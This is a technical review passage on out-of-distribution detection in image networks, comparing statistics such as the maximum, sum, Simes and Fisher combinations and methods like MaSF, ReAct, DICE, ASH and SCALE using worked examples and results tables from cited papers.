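The same trade-off applies to choosing between the maximum and the sum. With 512 independent deviations that each follow a standard normal distribution on ID inputs, and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold $t$ for the maximum satisfies $\Phi(t)^{512}=0.95$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives $t\approx3.72$. The sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{512}\approx22.6$, so its threshold is $1.645\times22.6\approx37.2$.

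If an OOD input shifts one unit by $\delta$, the detection rates are

$$P_{\max}=1-\Phi(t-\delta)\,\Phi(t)^{511},\qquad P_{\text{sum}}=1-\Phi\!\left(1.645-\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{512}}\right)$$

If it shifts every unit by $\delta$, they are

$$P_{\max}=1-\Phi(t-\delta)^{512},\qquad P_{\text{sum}}=1-\Phi\!\left(1.645-\sqrt{512}\,\delta\right)$$

| Effect of the OOD input | Maximum | Sum | Norm | Log-sum-exp |
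|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit shifts by 5 | 90 | 8 | 19 | 72 |
| All units shift by 0.2 | 10.5 | 99.8 | 16 | 97 |
| One unit shifts by 1.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

*Share of OOD inputs detected, in percent, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The figures for the norm and log-sum-exp are approximations.*

A shift of 5 in one unit has little effect on a sum with a standard deviation of 22.6. A shift of 0.2 in every unit adds 102 to the sum, or 4.5 standard deviations, although no single unit looks unusual. The norm responds to the total squared shift, which is similar in the two cases (25 and 20.5). It detects both poorly, but it does not lose sensitivity when half the units shift up and half shift down, which would cancel in the sum. Log-sum-exp is a good compromise between the maximum and the sum. It behaves like the maximum if the deviations are first multiplied by a large constant, and like the sum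 if the constant is small.

Statisticians call the case with few shifted units a sparse alternative and the case with many a dense one. *Global Testing Under Sparse Alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) compares the maximum absolute deviation with the sum of squares, which ranks inputs the same way as the norm. To detect a single shifted unit among $p$, the sum of squares needs a shift of about $p^{1/4}$, while the maximum needs only about $\sqrt{2\log p}$. With 512 units the difference is modest, 4.8 for the sum of squares and 3.5 for the maximum. With the 100,352 numbers in ResNet-50's last activation maps, the required shifts would be 17.8 and 4.8.

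As the number of units $p$ tends to infinity, the sum of squares is essentially optimal when at least $\sqrt p$ units shift, and the maximum is optimal when at most $p^{1/4}$ do. For 512 units, these boundaries would be roughly 23 and 5. Between them, Arias-Castro and colleagues recommend the higher criticism statistic. It counts how many units exceed a threshold, compares the count with the number expected by chance, and repeats this over all thresholds to find the largest standardised excess. Among 512 units, about 23 should deviate by more than 2 standard deviations in either direction by chance, and this count has a standard deviation of 4.7. If 40 units do, the count is 3.5 standard deviations above its expected value, even if no single unit is extreme.

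None of these rules reliably detects the inputs in the third row of the table, which resemble near-OOD inputs that change one unit slightly. In theory, no test can reliably detect a shift in just one of $p$ independent units if the shift is below about $\sqrt{2\log p}$, and a shift of 1.5 is far below that limit when there are 512 units. A detector that monitored only the affected unit would catch 44% of such inputs, compared with 6% for one that monitors all 512. Most of the loss comes from not knowing which unit to monitor.

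When the number of shifted units is unknown, a detector can use both the sum and the maximum. If each is allowed a 2.5% false alarm rate, the combined rate is at most 5%. In the example, the pair would detect about 87% of the inputs with one large shift and 99.5% of those with many small ones. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two statistics become independent as the number of variables grows, even for some kinds of dependent data. Its combined test performed well in simulations with both sparse and dense signals. *Asymptotic Independence of the Quadratic form and Maximum of Independent Random Variables* (2022) uses Fisher's rule to build a similar combined test.

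### Correlated units

Real channels are correlated, which hurts the sum most. If every pair of the 512 units has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum rises from 22.6 to 163, and the old threshold would flag 41% of ID inputs. Raising the threshold restores a 5% false-alarm rate, but the sum then detects only 15% of the inputs that shift every unit by 0.2, down from 99.8%. The maximum barely changes and still detects about 90% of the inputs with one unit shifted by 5.

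An input can also be abnormal when every neuron is within its usual range, if the combination of values never occurs in training. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, illustrate this with two neurons that normally rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.9 and an input puts one neuron 2 standard deviations above its mean and the other 2 below, neither value is unusual on its own. But the input's Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean relative to the data's spread in each direction, is 8.9.

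Removing the correlations can therefore make small shifts easier to detect. If every pair of the 512 units had a correlation of 0.9, subtracting the average over all units would leave each with a standard deviation of 0.32. A shift of 1.5 would then be 4.7 standard deviations, and the maximum would detect about 85% of such inputs instead of 6%. The general version of this step is whitening, a linear transformation that makes the units uncorrelated.

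Whitening requires a good estimate of the covariance matrix, which holds the variances of the units and the covariances between them, and this is hard to get from too little data. *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig et al., 2021) computed Mahalanobis distances in each layer of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class. With a separate covariance matrix for each class, the detector caught none of the OOD images in three test sets. Keeping a random quarter of the channels raised the detection rates to between 41.5% and 82.9%, because smaller matrices are easier to estimate.

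### Max-Simes-Fisher

Max-Simes-Fisher (MaSF), the main detector that Haroush and colleagues propose, avoids large covariance matrices by using a separate rule at each stage:

1. In each channel of every convolutional and fully connected layer, it takes the maximum over image positions.
2. It compares this maximum with the values for training images of the predicted class and converts it into a p-value.
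3. It combines the p-values of the channels in each layer with Simes.
4. It combines the layers with Fisher.
5. It compares the result with the results for other ID images of the same class, which gives a final p-value.

The p-values in step 2 are two-sided, so an unusually high peak counts as abnormal just as an unusually low one does. MaSF takes a maximum over positions but does not treat a strong response as a sign of familiarity. (Simes takes a minimum in step 3, although the paper's pseudocode prints a maximum.)

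Step 5 controls the false-alarm rate even when channels and layers are correlated, provided that its images were not used to train the network. The guarantee weakens when the classifier picks the wrong class. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, a nominal rate of 5% guarantees only that at most 9.75% of ID images raise an alarm. Haroush and colleagues used training images in step 5 for their main comparisons, so the guarantee does not apply to them. A separate experiment with held-out images gave similar detection rates.

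The tests covered every way of using the mean or maximum over positions with Simes or Fisher over channels and layers, on 18 combinations of network, in-distribution data and out-of-distribution data. The networks were a DenseNet and a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN.

| Positions | Channels | Layers | Average detection rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Simes | Fisher | 96.4 | 4.7 |
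| Maximum | Fisher | Fisher | 95.3 | 4.9 |
| Maximum | Simes | Simes | 95.3 | 5.9 |
| Mean | Simes | Fisher | 91.1 | 8.6 |
| Maximum | Fisher | Simes | 90.1 | 10.7 |
| Mean | Fisher | Fisher | 89.8 | 8.8 |
| Mean | Simes | Simes | 87.9 | 9.5 |
| Mean | Fisher | Simes | 80.1 | 14.3 |

*Share of OOD images detected, in percent, when the detector flags 5% of ID images, from Haroush and colleagues. This is 100% minus the FPR95.*

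Taking the maximum over positions instead of the mean adds 5 to 10 points. When Fisher's method is used to combine layers, combining channels with Simes' method instead of Fisher's adds only about one point.

Haroush and colleagues offer two explanations for why Simes works better than Fisher for combining channels. Either only a few channels behave abnormally, or the channels are so strongly correlated that Fisher becomes uninformative. Another of their experiments supports the second explanation. When they kept a random 10% of the channels in each layer, the average detection rate fell only from 96.4% to 95.2%. If only a few channels were abnormal, discarding 90% at random would usually remove them.

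Using many layers made a much larger difference than the choice of rule. The best single-layer version detected 64.7% of OOD images on average, while the version using all layers detected 96.4%. Some of this gain may come from low-level traces of image processing, which early layers can pick up. The benchmark uses resized images from Tiny ImageNet and from LSUN, a collection of scenes. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, MaSF detected 97.2% of the resized LSUN images but only 47.8% of the cropped ones. The MSP, which depends only on the network's output, detected more of the cropped images (28.4%) than of the resized ones (16.6%).

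### Diluting the evidence on near-OOD images

On near-OOD images, using every layer can be a disadvantage. With the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, MaSF detected 32.4% of CIFAR-100 images and the MSP detected 33.7%. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the MSP detected 17.6% and MaSF detected 5.7%, barely more than the 5% that random flagging would detect.

Fisher's rule helps explain this. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which near-OOD and ID images share, so their p-values add noise but no signal. Suppose the last of 30 independent layers gives a p-value of 0.001 and the others give typical values. The last layer raises the Fisher statistic by about 12, but the statistic's standard deviation over 30 layers is about 11. The combined p-value is about 0.14, too high to flag the input as OOD. Positive correlation between layers, which Haroush and colleagues observed in both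 networks, increases the standard deviation further.

They tried giving the last layer a fixed share of the total weight.

| Detector | 18 benchmark pairings | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MaSF, 5% on last layer | 96.7 | 17.3 |
| MaSF, 25% on last layer | 94.2 | 23.2 |
| MaSF, 50% on last layer | 72.2 | 23.1 |
| MSP | 46.8 | 27.6 |

*Average detection rate in percent at 5% false alarms, from Haroush and colleagues. The last column averages both directions and both networks.*

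Putting more weight on the last layer improves detection of near-OOD images up to a point and somewhat worsens detection elsewhere, but the average stays below that of the MSP. The comparison depends on the ID dataset. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the version with 25% of the weight on the last layer slightly outperforms the MSP on both networks, but with CIFAR-100 as ID it is far worse.

Haroush and colleagues attribute the failures on CIFAR-100 partly to coarse p-values. With 500 images per class, the smallest possible p-value is about 1/500. In a layer with 512 channels, the Simes method multiplies the smallest p-value by 512, so a single extreme channel cannot produce a low combined value. At least 21 channels would have to reach the minimum before the Simes value fell below 0.05. Using the smallest p-value without a correction would not help, because if the channels were independent, 64% of ordinary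 ID images would have at least one channel at the minimum.

### Alarms when any neuron leaves its range

A simpler detector stores the lowest and highest value of each neuron in the training data and raises an alarm when any neuron leaves its range. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build such a monitor for layers near the output, with separate ranges for each class. In their small example, one class has a range of 0 to 0.04 for one neuron and 0.27 to 0.39 for another, and the two ranges form a rectangular box. If the network assigned an input with values of 0.05 and 0.30 to this class, the monitor would raise an alarm because the first value is 0.01 too high.

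If the range of neuron $i$ runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$ and its current value is $v_i$, the monitor raises an alarm when

$$\max_i\,\max(l_i-v_i,\;v_i-u_i)>0$$

This is a maximum over deviations, so one neuron is enough to trigger it. That makes it sensitive to sparse changes, but false alarms accumulate as the number of neurons grows. Suppose the training data for a class contain $n$ images, and a new ID image comes from the same distribution. Each of the $n+1$ images is equally likely to have the highest value for a given neuron, so the new image exceeds the range with probability $1/(n+1)$. It falls below the range with the same probability. With $p$ independent neurons, the false-alarm rate is

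$$1-\left(1-\frac{2}{n+1}\right)^p$$

| Neurons | 500 training images | 5,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 512 | 87% | 19% |
| 2,048 | almost 100% | 56% |

Actual rates should be lower because correlated neurons tend to leave their ranges together, which concentrates the violations in fewer images. Also, a neuron whose training minimum is zero cannot fall below its range after ReLU.

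Henzinger and colleagues argue that false warnings occur only while the ranges are still growing, and that these warnings show that more training data is needed. That holds if the ranges eventually stop growing, but under the formula above, the chance that a new image extends a range is nonzero for any finite training set. The researchers also suggest enlarging the boxes, but this amounts to raising the threshold, so the detector is more likely to miss subtle changes. As another remedy, they split each class's training images into clusters and give each cluster its own box, which removes empty space between clusters where unfamiliar inputs could otherwise pass as ID.

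Activation-pattern monitors record only whether each neuron is on or off. The monitors in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) store every pattern that occurs in training and raise an alarm when a new input produces a pattern not among them. Unlike checking each neuron's value against its own range, this can catch an odd combination of ordinary values. But the number of possible patterns doubles with each added neuron, so many familiar inputs also produce new patterns. To reduce false alarms, the monitors accept patterns that differ from a stored one in only a few neurons. With a suitable limit on the number of differences, they flagged a significant portion of the network's misclassifications and raised few false alarms.

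*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a monitor that also accepts any pattern that a small change to a training input could produce. In a test with images from a vehicle, this cut the false-alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%, while detection of conditions such as darkness or ice on the track stayed about the same. Some monitors in the study had no false alarms, but they raised hardly any warnings.

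GRAM, a detector that Haroush and colleagues compare with MaSF, adds up violations instead of reacting to each one. It measures how far each channel's summary values lie outside their training ranges, adds these distances within each layer and then combines the layers. Its average detection rate on the 18 pairings was 94.9%. The summary values come from products of activation maps. These products are slow to compute, so the researchers tested whether they mattered. In a simplified version of GRAM, channel maxima gave a detection rate of 91.7% and the products gave 89.3%. Without the comparison with the training range, the products gave only 54.6%. Much of GRAM's success therefore seems to come from measuring each channel against its own normal range.

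### Channel densities with learned weights

A range or a standardised deviation poorly describes a channel with two typical values. Suppose a channel that responds to ears has an activation near 8 for dogs and near 0 for cars, and the training data contains equal numbers of each. Its mean is about 4, so an unfamiliar animal with an activation of 4 has a deviation close to zero, even though no training image has an activation near 4.

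Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020), in *Task-agnostic Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, handle such channels by estimating how common each activation is. They place a small bell curve around the value of each of 5,000 training images and average the curves. For the pooled activation $h_k$ of channel $k$, the estimate for input $x$ is

$$\hat p_k(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(h_k(x)-h_k(x_i))^2}{s_k^2}\right)$$

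where $s_k$ is the width of the curves and $N$ the number of images. An activation of 4 in the example would get an estimate near zero. The method needs no class labels, so it also works for networks that locate or outline objects. Estimating one channel at a time avoids the large amount of data needed to estimate a joint distribution over hundreds of channels.

The familiarity score is a weighted sum of these estimates over the channels of all layers:

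$$S(x)=\sum_k \alpha_k\,\hat p_k(x)$$

Logistic regression, a simple classifier, learns the weights $\alpha_k$ by separating training images from adversarial versions of them, whose pixels are changed slightly to mislead the network. Erdil and colleagues say that the regression takes dependencies between channels into account, but it can do so only by adjusting the weights. Because the score adds up one term per channel, it cannot represent values that are unusual only in combination, like the two neurons' deviations of 2 and −2.

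The learned weights are useful only if OOD inputs affect the same channels as adversarial changes do. There is no strong reason to expect this for near-OOD inputs, and the same concern applies to the noisy images used to tune DAVIS and Catalyst. Erdil and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of the best existing methods for classifiers and substantially better results for other networks. Their OOD sets for the CIFAR classifiers were house numbers, scenes and Tiny ImageNet, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the method separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

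### Selecting channels that separate the training classes

Channel selection gives some channels a weight of zero. Yuan, He and colleagues, in *Discriminability-Driven Channel Selection for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep the penultimate features that best distinguish the training classes. They first clip each feature to within a few standard deviations of its training mean and cap very large values. Then they average each feature over the images of every class, which gives one number per class, and rank the features by

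$$J_k=a\,S_k-(1-a)\,V_k$$

Here $S_k$ is the average similarity between the class averages of feature $k$, $V_k$ is their variance, and $a$ sets the balance between the two. The detector keeps the features with the lowest $J_k$, sets the rest to zero and computes the energy score.

The formula for $S_k$ uses cosine similarity, which is always 1 for two positive numbers. If the class averages are positive, as they are in most classifiers, $S_k$ would be the same for every feature, and the ranking would depend only on the variance. But Yuan and colleagues report that the value of $a$ affects performance, so their implementation may differ from the printed formula.

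With a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, the full method lowered the energy score's average FPR95 from 26.55% to 13.57%. Clipping alone lowered it to 14.70% and selection alone to 23.65%, so most of the improvement came from clipping. On ImageNet with MobileNetV2, the best setting kept 1,050 of 1,280 features, so the method works by removing a minority of poor features.

In preliminary experiments, Haroush and colleagues found no substantial evidence that choosing channels by how well they separate classes was better than choosing them at random. The two findings are compatible because the detectors use channels differently. Every feature contributes to the logits used in the energy score, and one that carries little class information mostly adds noise. MaSF tests only whether a channel's value is unusual for the predicted class, and a channel can be useful for that even if it separates the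 classes poorly.

Yuan and colleagues did not test their criterion on near-OOD images, where it could discard useful features. A feature that distinguishes wolves from dogs may vary little among the training classes if none of them is a wolf. The criterion would then rank that feature low and rank features for ears and fur high, because those separate dogs from cars, even though they also respond to wolves.

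## Whether unfamiliar inputs raise or lower activations

A detector can treat a large activation as a sign that an input is familiar or as a warning that it is OOD, and the right choice depends on how OOD inputs change a network's activations. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) argues that OOD inputs produce lower activations because they lack the features the network has learned. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) reports that OOD inputs push some units far above their usual values. These findings are compatible, because a few units can rise sharply while the average over all units falls.

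### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer study open-set recognition, where the unfamiliar images come from classes that the researchers withheld from training. They want to explain why the maximum logit works as a detector. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training produces features that help to tell the known classes apart. Nothing in training rewards a feature that only unknown classes have.
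2. An object from a novel class therefore activates fewer of the learned features, and activates them less strongly, than an object from a known class.
3. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so the largest logit falls too.
4. A detector that flags low maximum logits is responding to the absence of familiar features and not to the presence of anything new.

The third step does not necessarily follow from the second. If a feature has a negative weight for some class, a weaker activation raises that class's logit. A single strong feature with a large positive weight can also make up for many weak ones. Both steps therefore need to be tested with measurements.

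### Norms, counts and blurred objects

Some of the evidence concerns the feature norm, which is the length of the penultimate feature vector:

$$\lVert h\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_k h_k^2}$$

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploiting Discrepancy in Feature Statistic for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that Vaze and colleagues found the norm is often larger for known classes than for novel ones, and keeps growing for known classes during training.

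Dietterich and Guyer also counted how many features exceed a given threshold. On CIFAR-10, with six known classes and four novel ones, about ten features exceeded a threshold of 1 for known-class images, compared with about six for novel-class images. A network trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes showed the same pattern. The features' contributions to the predicted class (each activation multiplied by its weight) also showed it.

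In another experiment, Dietterich and Guyer blurred the main object in photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with outlines of the objects, and compared the activations before and after. They divided the features into four types by whether the object raises or lowers the activation and whether the feature's weight for the predicted class is positive or negative. When they sorted the images by maximum logit, detection accuracy closely followed the contribution of positively weighted features that the object activates. They conclude that better detection requires object features specific enough that novel objects do not activate them.

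Part of this result follows from arithmetic, since those contributions are terms in the maximum logit. The counts are more direct evidence for the second step.

### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer tested three predictions of the hypothesis. The first was that the maximum logit would detect novel classes better than the Mahalanobis distance. The maximum logit uses only the features relevant to each class, whereas the Mahalanobis distance weights features the same way for every class.

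| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 88.3 | 75.7 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 73.2 |
| MSP | 87.8 | 72.6 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 71.8 |
| DICE | 86.8 | 73.8 | 77.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.7 | 54.0 | 45.4 | 63.5 | 51.5 |

*AUROC in percent for known against novel classes, from Dietterich and Guyer. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.*

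The Mahalanobis distance is close to chance on three of the five tests, which fits the hypothesis. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of using class-specific features, because the two scores differ in other ways too. For example, the Mahalanobis distance also treats unusually strong activations as abnormal.

The second prediction was that hiding a familiar object would make it look novel. On PASCAL VOC, the AUROC for separating known from novel classes fell from 67.1% with ordinary images to 54.0% when only the known objects were blurred. But a detector of genuine novelty might make the same mistake, because a blurred patch is also unusual.

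The third prediction was that training on extra classes would help. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as novel. They trained one network on the known classes alone and another on those plus the remaining 80. For both networks, the score was the maximum logit over the ten known classes. The extra classes raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%.

They also made many features more specialised. With ordinary training, every feature was active on at least 20% of the known-class images, whereas with the extra classes, five features were active on 2% or less. Novel images still produced lower activations than known ones, and the Mahalanobis distance reached only 58.8%. This result is more useful as practical advice than as a test of the hypothesis, because other accounts of detection would also predict a benefit from more varied training data.

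*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) interprets its results as support. Cropped OOD images were easier to tell from CIFAR-10 than resized ones. The paper attributes this to cropping breaking up the overall structure of a scene and leaving fewer familiar features. The MSP also detected more cropped than resized images in the experiments of Haroush and colleagues. But the explanation came after the results, and neither set of experiments measured how many familiar features the images contained.

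### The feature mean on ImageNet

Guan and colleagues tested the claim of lower activations on the ResNet-50 and the four OOD sets that Sun and colleagues had used for ReAct. Their statistic is the mean of the $d$ penultimate features:

$$Z(x)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}h_k(x)$$

The mean activation over channels, rather than positions, was higher for ImageNet images than for any of the four OOD sets. The expected activation, summed over all 2,048 features, was 862 for ImageNet, 644 for iNaturalist, and between 722 and 759 for the other three sets.

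The sums are not quite comparable. The ImageNet figure is an average over training images, while Guan and colleagues calculated the OOD figures from a fitted distribution, with a skewness chosen to overestimate the sums. A better test is to use the mean alone as a familiarity score, which doesn't use the final layer's weights. It had an average AUROC of 87.08% and an FPR95 of 44.68%, better than the 86.17% and 58.41% for the energy score, which depends on those weights.

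The feature norm also works as a score. FeatureNorm, a detector that uses the norm of the activations in a selected block of the network, had an FPR95 of 35.45% in the same comparison. However, the norm squares each activation, so it gives more weight to large values than the mean does. If an OOD image strongly activates a few units, its norm can be high even when its mean is low.

The difference in means is less reliable on CIFAR-10. Guan and colleagues suggest that a network can separate ten classes by pointing their feature vectors in different directions, without making the vectors longer. With 100 or 1,000 classes, the directions are harder to keep apart, so training also makes the vectors longer.

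### ReAct: capping the largest features

ReAct replaces every penultimate feature above a cap $c$ with the cap:

$$\bar h_k=\min(h_k,c)$$

It then computes the logits and the energy score as usual. Sun and colleagues set the cap at the 90th percentile of ID activations, which is 1.00 for their ResNet-50. The cap therefore also reduces about a tenth of ID activations, and classification accuracy drops from 75.08% to 73.75% if the classifier uses the capped features.

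The idea of capping features came from plotting the average activation of each unit. The averages were nearly the same across units for ImageNet, but for iNaturalist they varied widely, and some units had very high averages. Capping the features lowered the FPR95 on iNaturalist from 55.72% to 20.38%.

| Cap | Percentile of ID activations | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.41 | 86.17 |
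| 2.25 | 99 | 44.57 | 90.45 |
| 1.50 | 95 | 35.39 | 92.39 |
| 1.00 | 90 | 31.43 | 92.95 |
| 0.72 | 80 | 41.51 | 89.54 |
| 0.50 | 65 | 74.62 | 74.14 |
| 0.06 | 10 | 74.70 | 57.55 |

*Average over four far-OOD sets, in percent, from Sun and colleagues.*

The lower rows are relevant to the familiarity hypothesis. With a cap of 0.06, a feature records little more than whether its unit is active, and detection is close to chance. Moderately high activations are therefore good evidence of familiarity, and only the most extreme ones distort the energy score.

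### The assumptions behind ReAct

Sun and colleagues explain the gain with a model of the activations. They assume that ID activations follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, with negative values set to zero. The cap then lowers the average activation by

$$\mathbb{E}[h-\bar h]=\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-(c-\mu)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

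where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its distribution function. For OOD activations they assume a larger variance and a positive skew, which means a longer tail of high values. Both increase the loss. With $\mu=0.5$, $c=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the cap lowers the average by 0.04. Doubling $\sigma$ increases the loss to 0.20. Keeping $\sigma$ at 0.5 and adding a moderate skew (−0.4 on their scale, where negative numbers mean a longer upper tail) increases it to 0.14. The cap therefore reduces OOD activations more than ID activations, and Sun and colleagues show that this carries over to the logits if the weights leading to each class have a positive sum.

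The model also gives both groups the same most common value, $\mu$. A longer upper tail then makes the OOD average higher than the ID average (0.82 against 0.54 in the example with skew). Guan and colleagues found the opposite on the same network. The argument for capping requires only that OOD activations exceed the cap by more on average, so it does not depend on the shared value of $\mu$. But it is not evidence that OOD inputs raise activations overall.

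The plots of unit averages also have a weakness, because the image sets differ in variety. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, so averaging over its images evens out the differences between units. The iNaturalist set contains only plants, which probably activate many of the same units. The unit averages for a single ImageNet class might therefore be just as uneven. But a lack of variety cannot fully explain the unevenness, because the unit averages were also positively skewed for the two scene collections, which are more diverse than the plant images.

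Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation causes the extreme values. It rescales each unit using the unit's training mean and variance, which are wrong for OOD images. When they recomputed these statistics on a batch of iNaturalist images, the unit averages became nearly constant and the AUROC rose to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct. Some of this follows from the procedure, because batch normalisation gives every unit a fixed mean and spread on whatever data supplied the statistics. The recomputation also requires a batch known to be OOD. Mismatched batch statistics are at most one cause, because networks with other forms of normalisation showed similar extremes. ReAct also helped those networks, lowering average FPR95 from 66.28% to 51.58% with group normalisation and from 50.34% to 26.80% with weight normalisation.

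### A lower mean with a higher logit

An invented example with five features shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the weights for the predicted class are (1, 1, 1, 1, 2) and the bias is zero.

| | Features | Mean | Norm | Logit | Logit with a cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 6 | 6 |
| OOD image | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 3.6 | 0.88 | 3.62 | 8 | 2.8 |

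The OOD image lacks four of the five familiar features, and its mean activation is lower than the ID image's. But its fifth feature is so strong and so heavily weighted that its logit is higher. A detector based on the logit would therefore rate the OOD image as more familiar. Capping the features at 1 leaves the ID logit at 6 but reduces the OOD logit to 2.8, so the OOD image now scores lower because of its missing features.

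The norm gives the wrong ranking here, which is a reason to distinguish it from the mean even though researchers often discuss them together.

If capping and the feature mean each capture part of this pattern, combining them should help. Guan and colleagues multiplied ReAct's energy score by $1+Z(x)$:

| OOD set | Energy score | Mean alone | ReAct | ReAct with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72 | 37.08 | 20.38 | 12.40 |
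| SUN | 59.26 | 45.06 | 24.20 | 17.68 |
| Places | 64.92 | 56.82 | 33.85 | 26.88 |
| Textures | 53.72 | 39.75 | 47.30 | 19.72 |
| Average | 58.41 | 44.68 | 31.43 | 19.17 |

*FPR95 in percent for ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, from Guan and colleagues; lower is better.*

The combination was better on every set and improved results most on textures, where capping alone had helped least. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, adding the mean raised ReAct's FPR95 from 31.65% to 33.20% but improved its AUROC by about one point.

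### DICE: removing weights

Three other detectors also change how the features reach the logits. DICE, short for directed sparsification, removes weights and leaves the activations alone. Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, start from the average contribution of feature $k$ to class $c$ over the training images:

$$v_{ck}=\mathbb{E}\left[w_{ck}h_k\right]$$

They keep the weights with the largest contributions and set the others to zero:

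$$f_c^{\text{DICE}}=\sum_k M_{ck}w_{ck}h_k+b_c$$

where $M_{ck}$ is 1 for the weights they keep and 0 for the rest. The detector then computes the energy score from these logits.

DICE removes some of the weights, on the reasoning that each class depends on only some of the features, while OOD images also activate many of the others erratically. If the features' contributions to a logit are independent, the logit's variance is the sum of their variances, so removing the erratic terms makes OOD scores less variable. On ImageNet, DICE lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 58.41% to 34.75%. The choice of weights mattered a great deal, since removing the same share at random raised FPR95 to 76.28%, and removing the smallest weights lowered it only to 52.81%.

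DICE does not remove an extreme activation if it occurs in an important feature. In the five-feature example, DICE would keep the fifth feature because it makes the largest contribution on ID images. Adding ReAct's cap limits the activation in such cases, and the combination had an FPR95 of 27.25%.

Sun and Li say that DICE strengthens the familiarity hypothesis because it concentrates on the main features of each class. But in Dietterich and Guyer's tests, where the novel classes came from the same or a related dataset, DICE was no better than the plain maximum logit. This suggests that DICE's gains come mostly from removing noise that far-OOD images cause.

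### ASH and SCALE: measuring how evenly activation is spread

ASH, short for activation shaping, removes low activations instead of high ones. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, choose a percentile $p$, often as high as 90, and find the corresponding threshold $t$ among the features of each image. They compare the sum of all features with the sum of those above the threshold:

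$$Q=\sum_k h_k,\qquad Q_p=\sum_{h_k>t}h_k,\qquad r=\frac{Q}{Q_p}$$

All three versions of ASH set the features below the threshold to zero. ASH-P leaves the $n$ remaining features unchanged, ASH-B sets each of them to $Q/n$, and ASH-S multiplies each of them by $e^r$.

SCALE uses the same factor but removes nothing:

$$h'_k=e^{r}h_k\quad\text{for every }k$$

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed SCALE in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* after analysing ASH, which they describe as seemingly at odds with ReAct. ASH removes low activations and amplifies high ones, while ReAct limits the high ones.

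The five-feature example shows why both can work. Suppose each method keeps only the fifth feature when it has to select one.

| Method | ID logit | OOD logit |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 8 |
| ReAct, cap of 1 | 6 | 2.8 |
| DICE | 2 | 7.2 |
| ASH-P | 2 | 7.2 |
| ASH-B | 10 | 8.8 |
| ASH-S | 297 | 24 |
| SCALE | 890 | 27 |

For the ID image, the fifth feature is one fifth of the total, so $r$ is 5 and the multiplier is 148. For the OOD image, the fifth feature makes up most of the total, so $r$ is only 1.22 and the multiplier is 3.4. The multiplier measures how evenly an image's activation is spread over the units, so it is low for an image that depends on a few extreme units. ASH-B also ranks the two images correctly, but it does so because it replaces the extreme value with the sum of all activations, which is lower for the OOD image.

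Xu and colleagues prove that $r$ is larger for ID images over a range of percentiles if the activations follow a normal distribution with negative values set to zero, and if the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for ID images. The lower activations that Dietterich and Guyer describe and the higher variance that Sun and colleagues describe would each make this ratio lower for OOD images. Xu and colleagues also plotted $r$ for ImageNet and iNaturalist images and found the two sets of values well separated.

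The assumption of a normal distribution is doubtful. Xu and colleagues support it by reporting average p-values between 0.083 and 0.296 from a goodness-of-fit test and noting that these are above 0.05, but the p-values would average about 0.5 if the distribution were normal. The measured separation in $r$ is therefore better evidence than the proof.

The two papers also differ on whether removing low activations helps. Djurisic and colleagues found that ASH-P lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 58.41% to 50.32% on ImageNet and also helped on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Xu and colleagues found that, with removal alone, AUROC fell steadily as they removed more. They tested on a different collection of OOD sets, which may explain some of the difference. Both groups found that the scaling factor contributes much more than removal, with ASH-S reaching an FPR95 of 22.80%, compared with 50.32% for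 ASH-P.

Capping adds little once the scaling factor is present. When Djurisic and colleagues applied ASH to features that ReAct had already capped, the FPR95 on ImageNet was 24.88%, slightly worse than for ASH alone. This is consistent with both methods correcting for the same extreme values.

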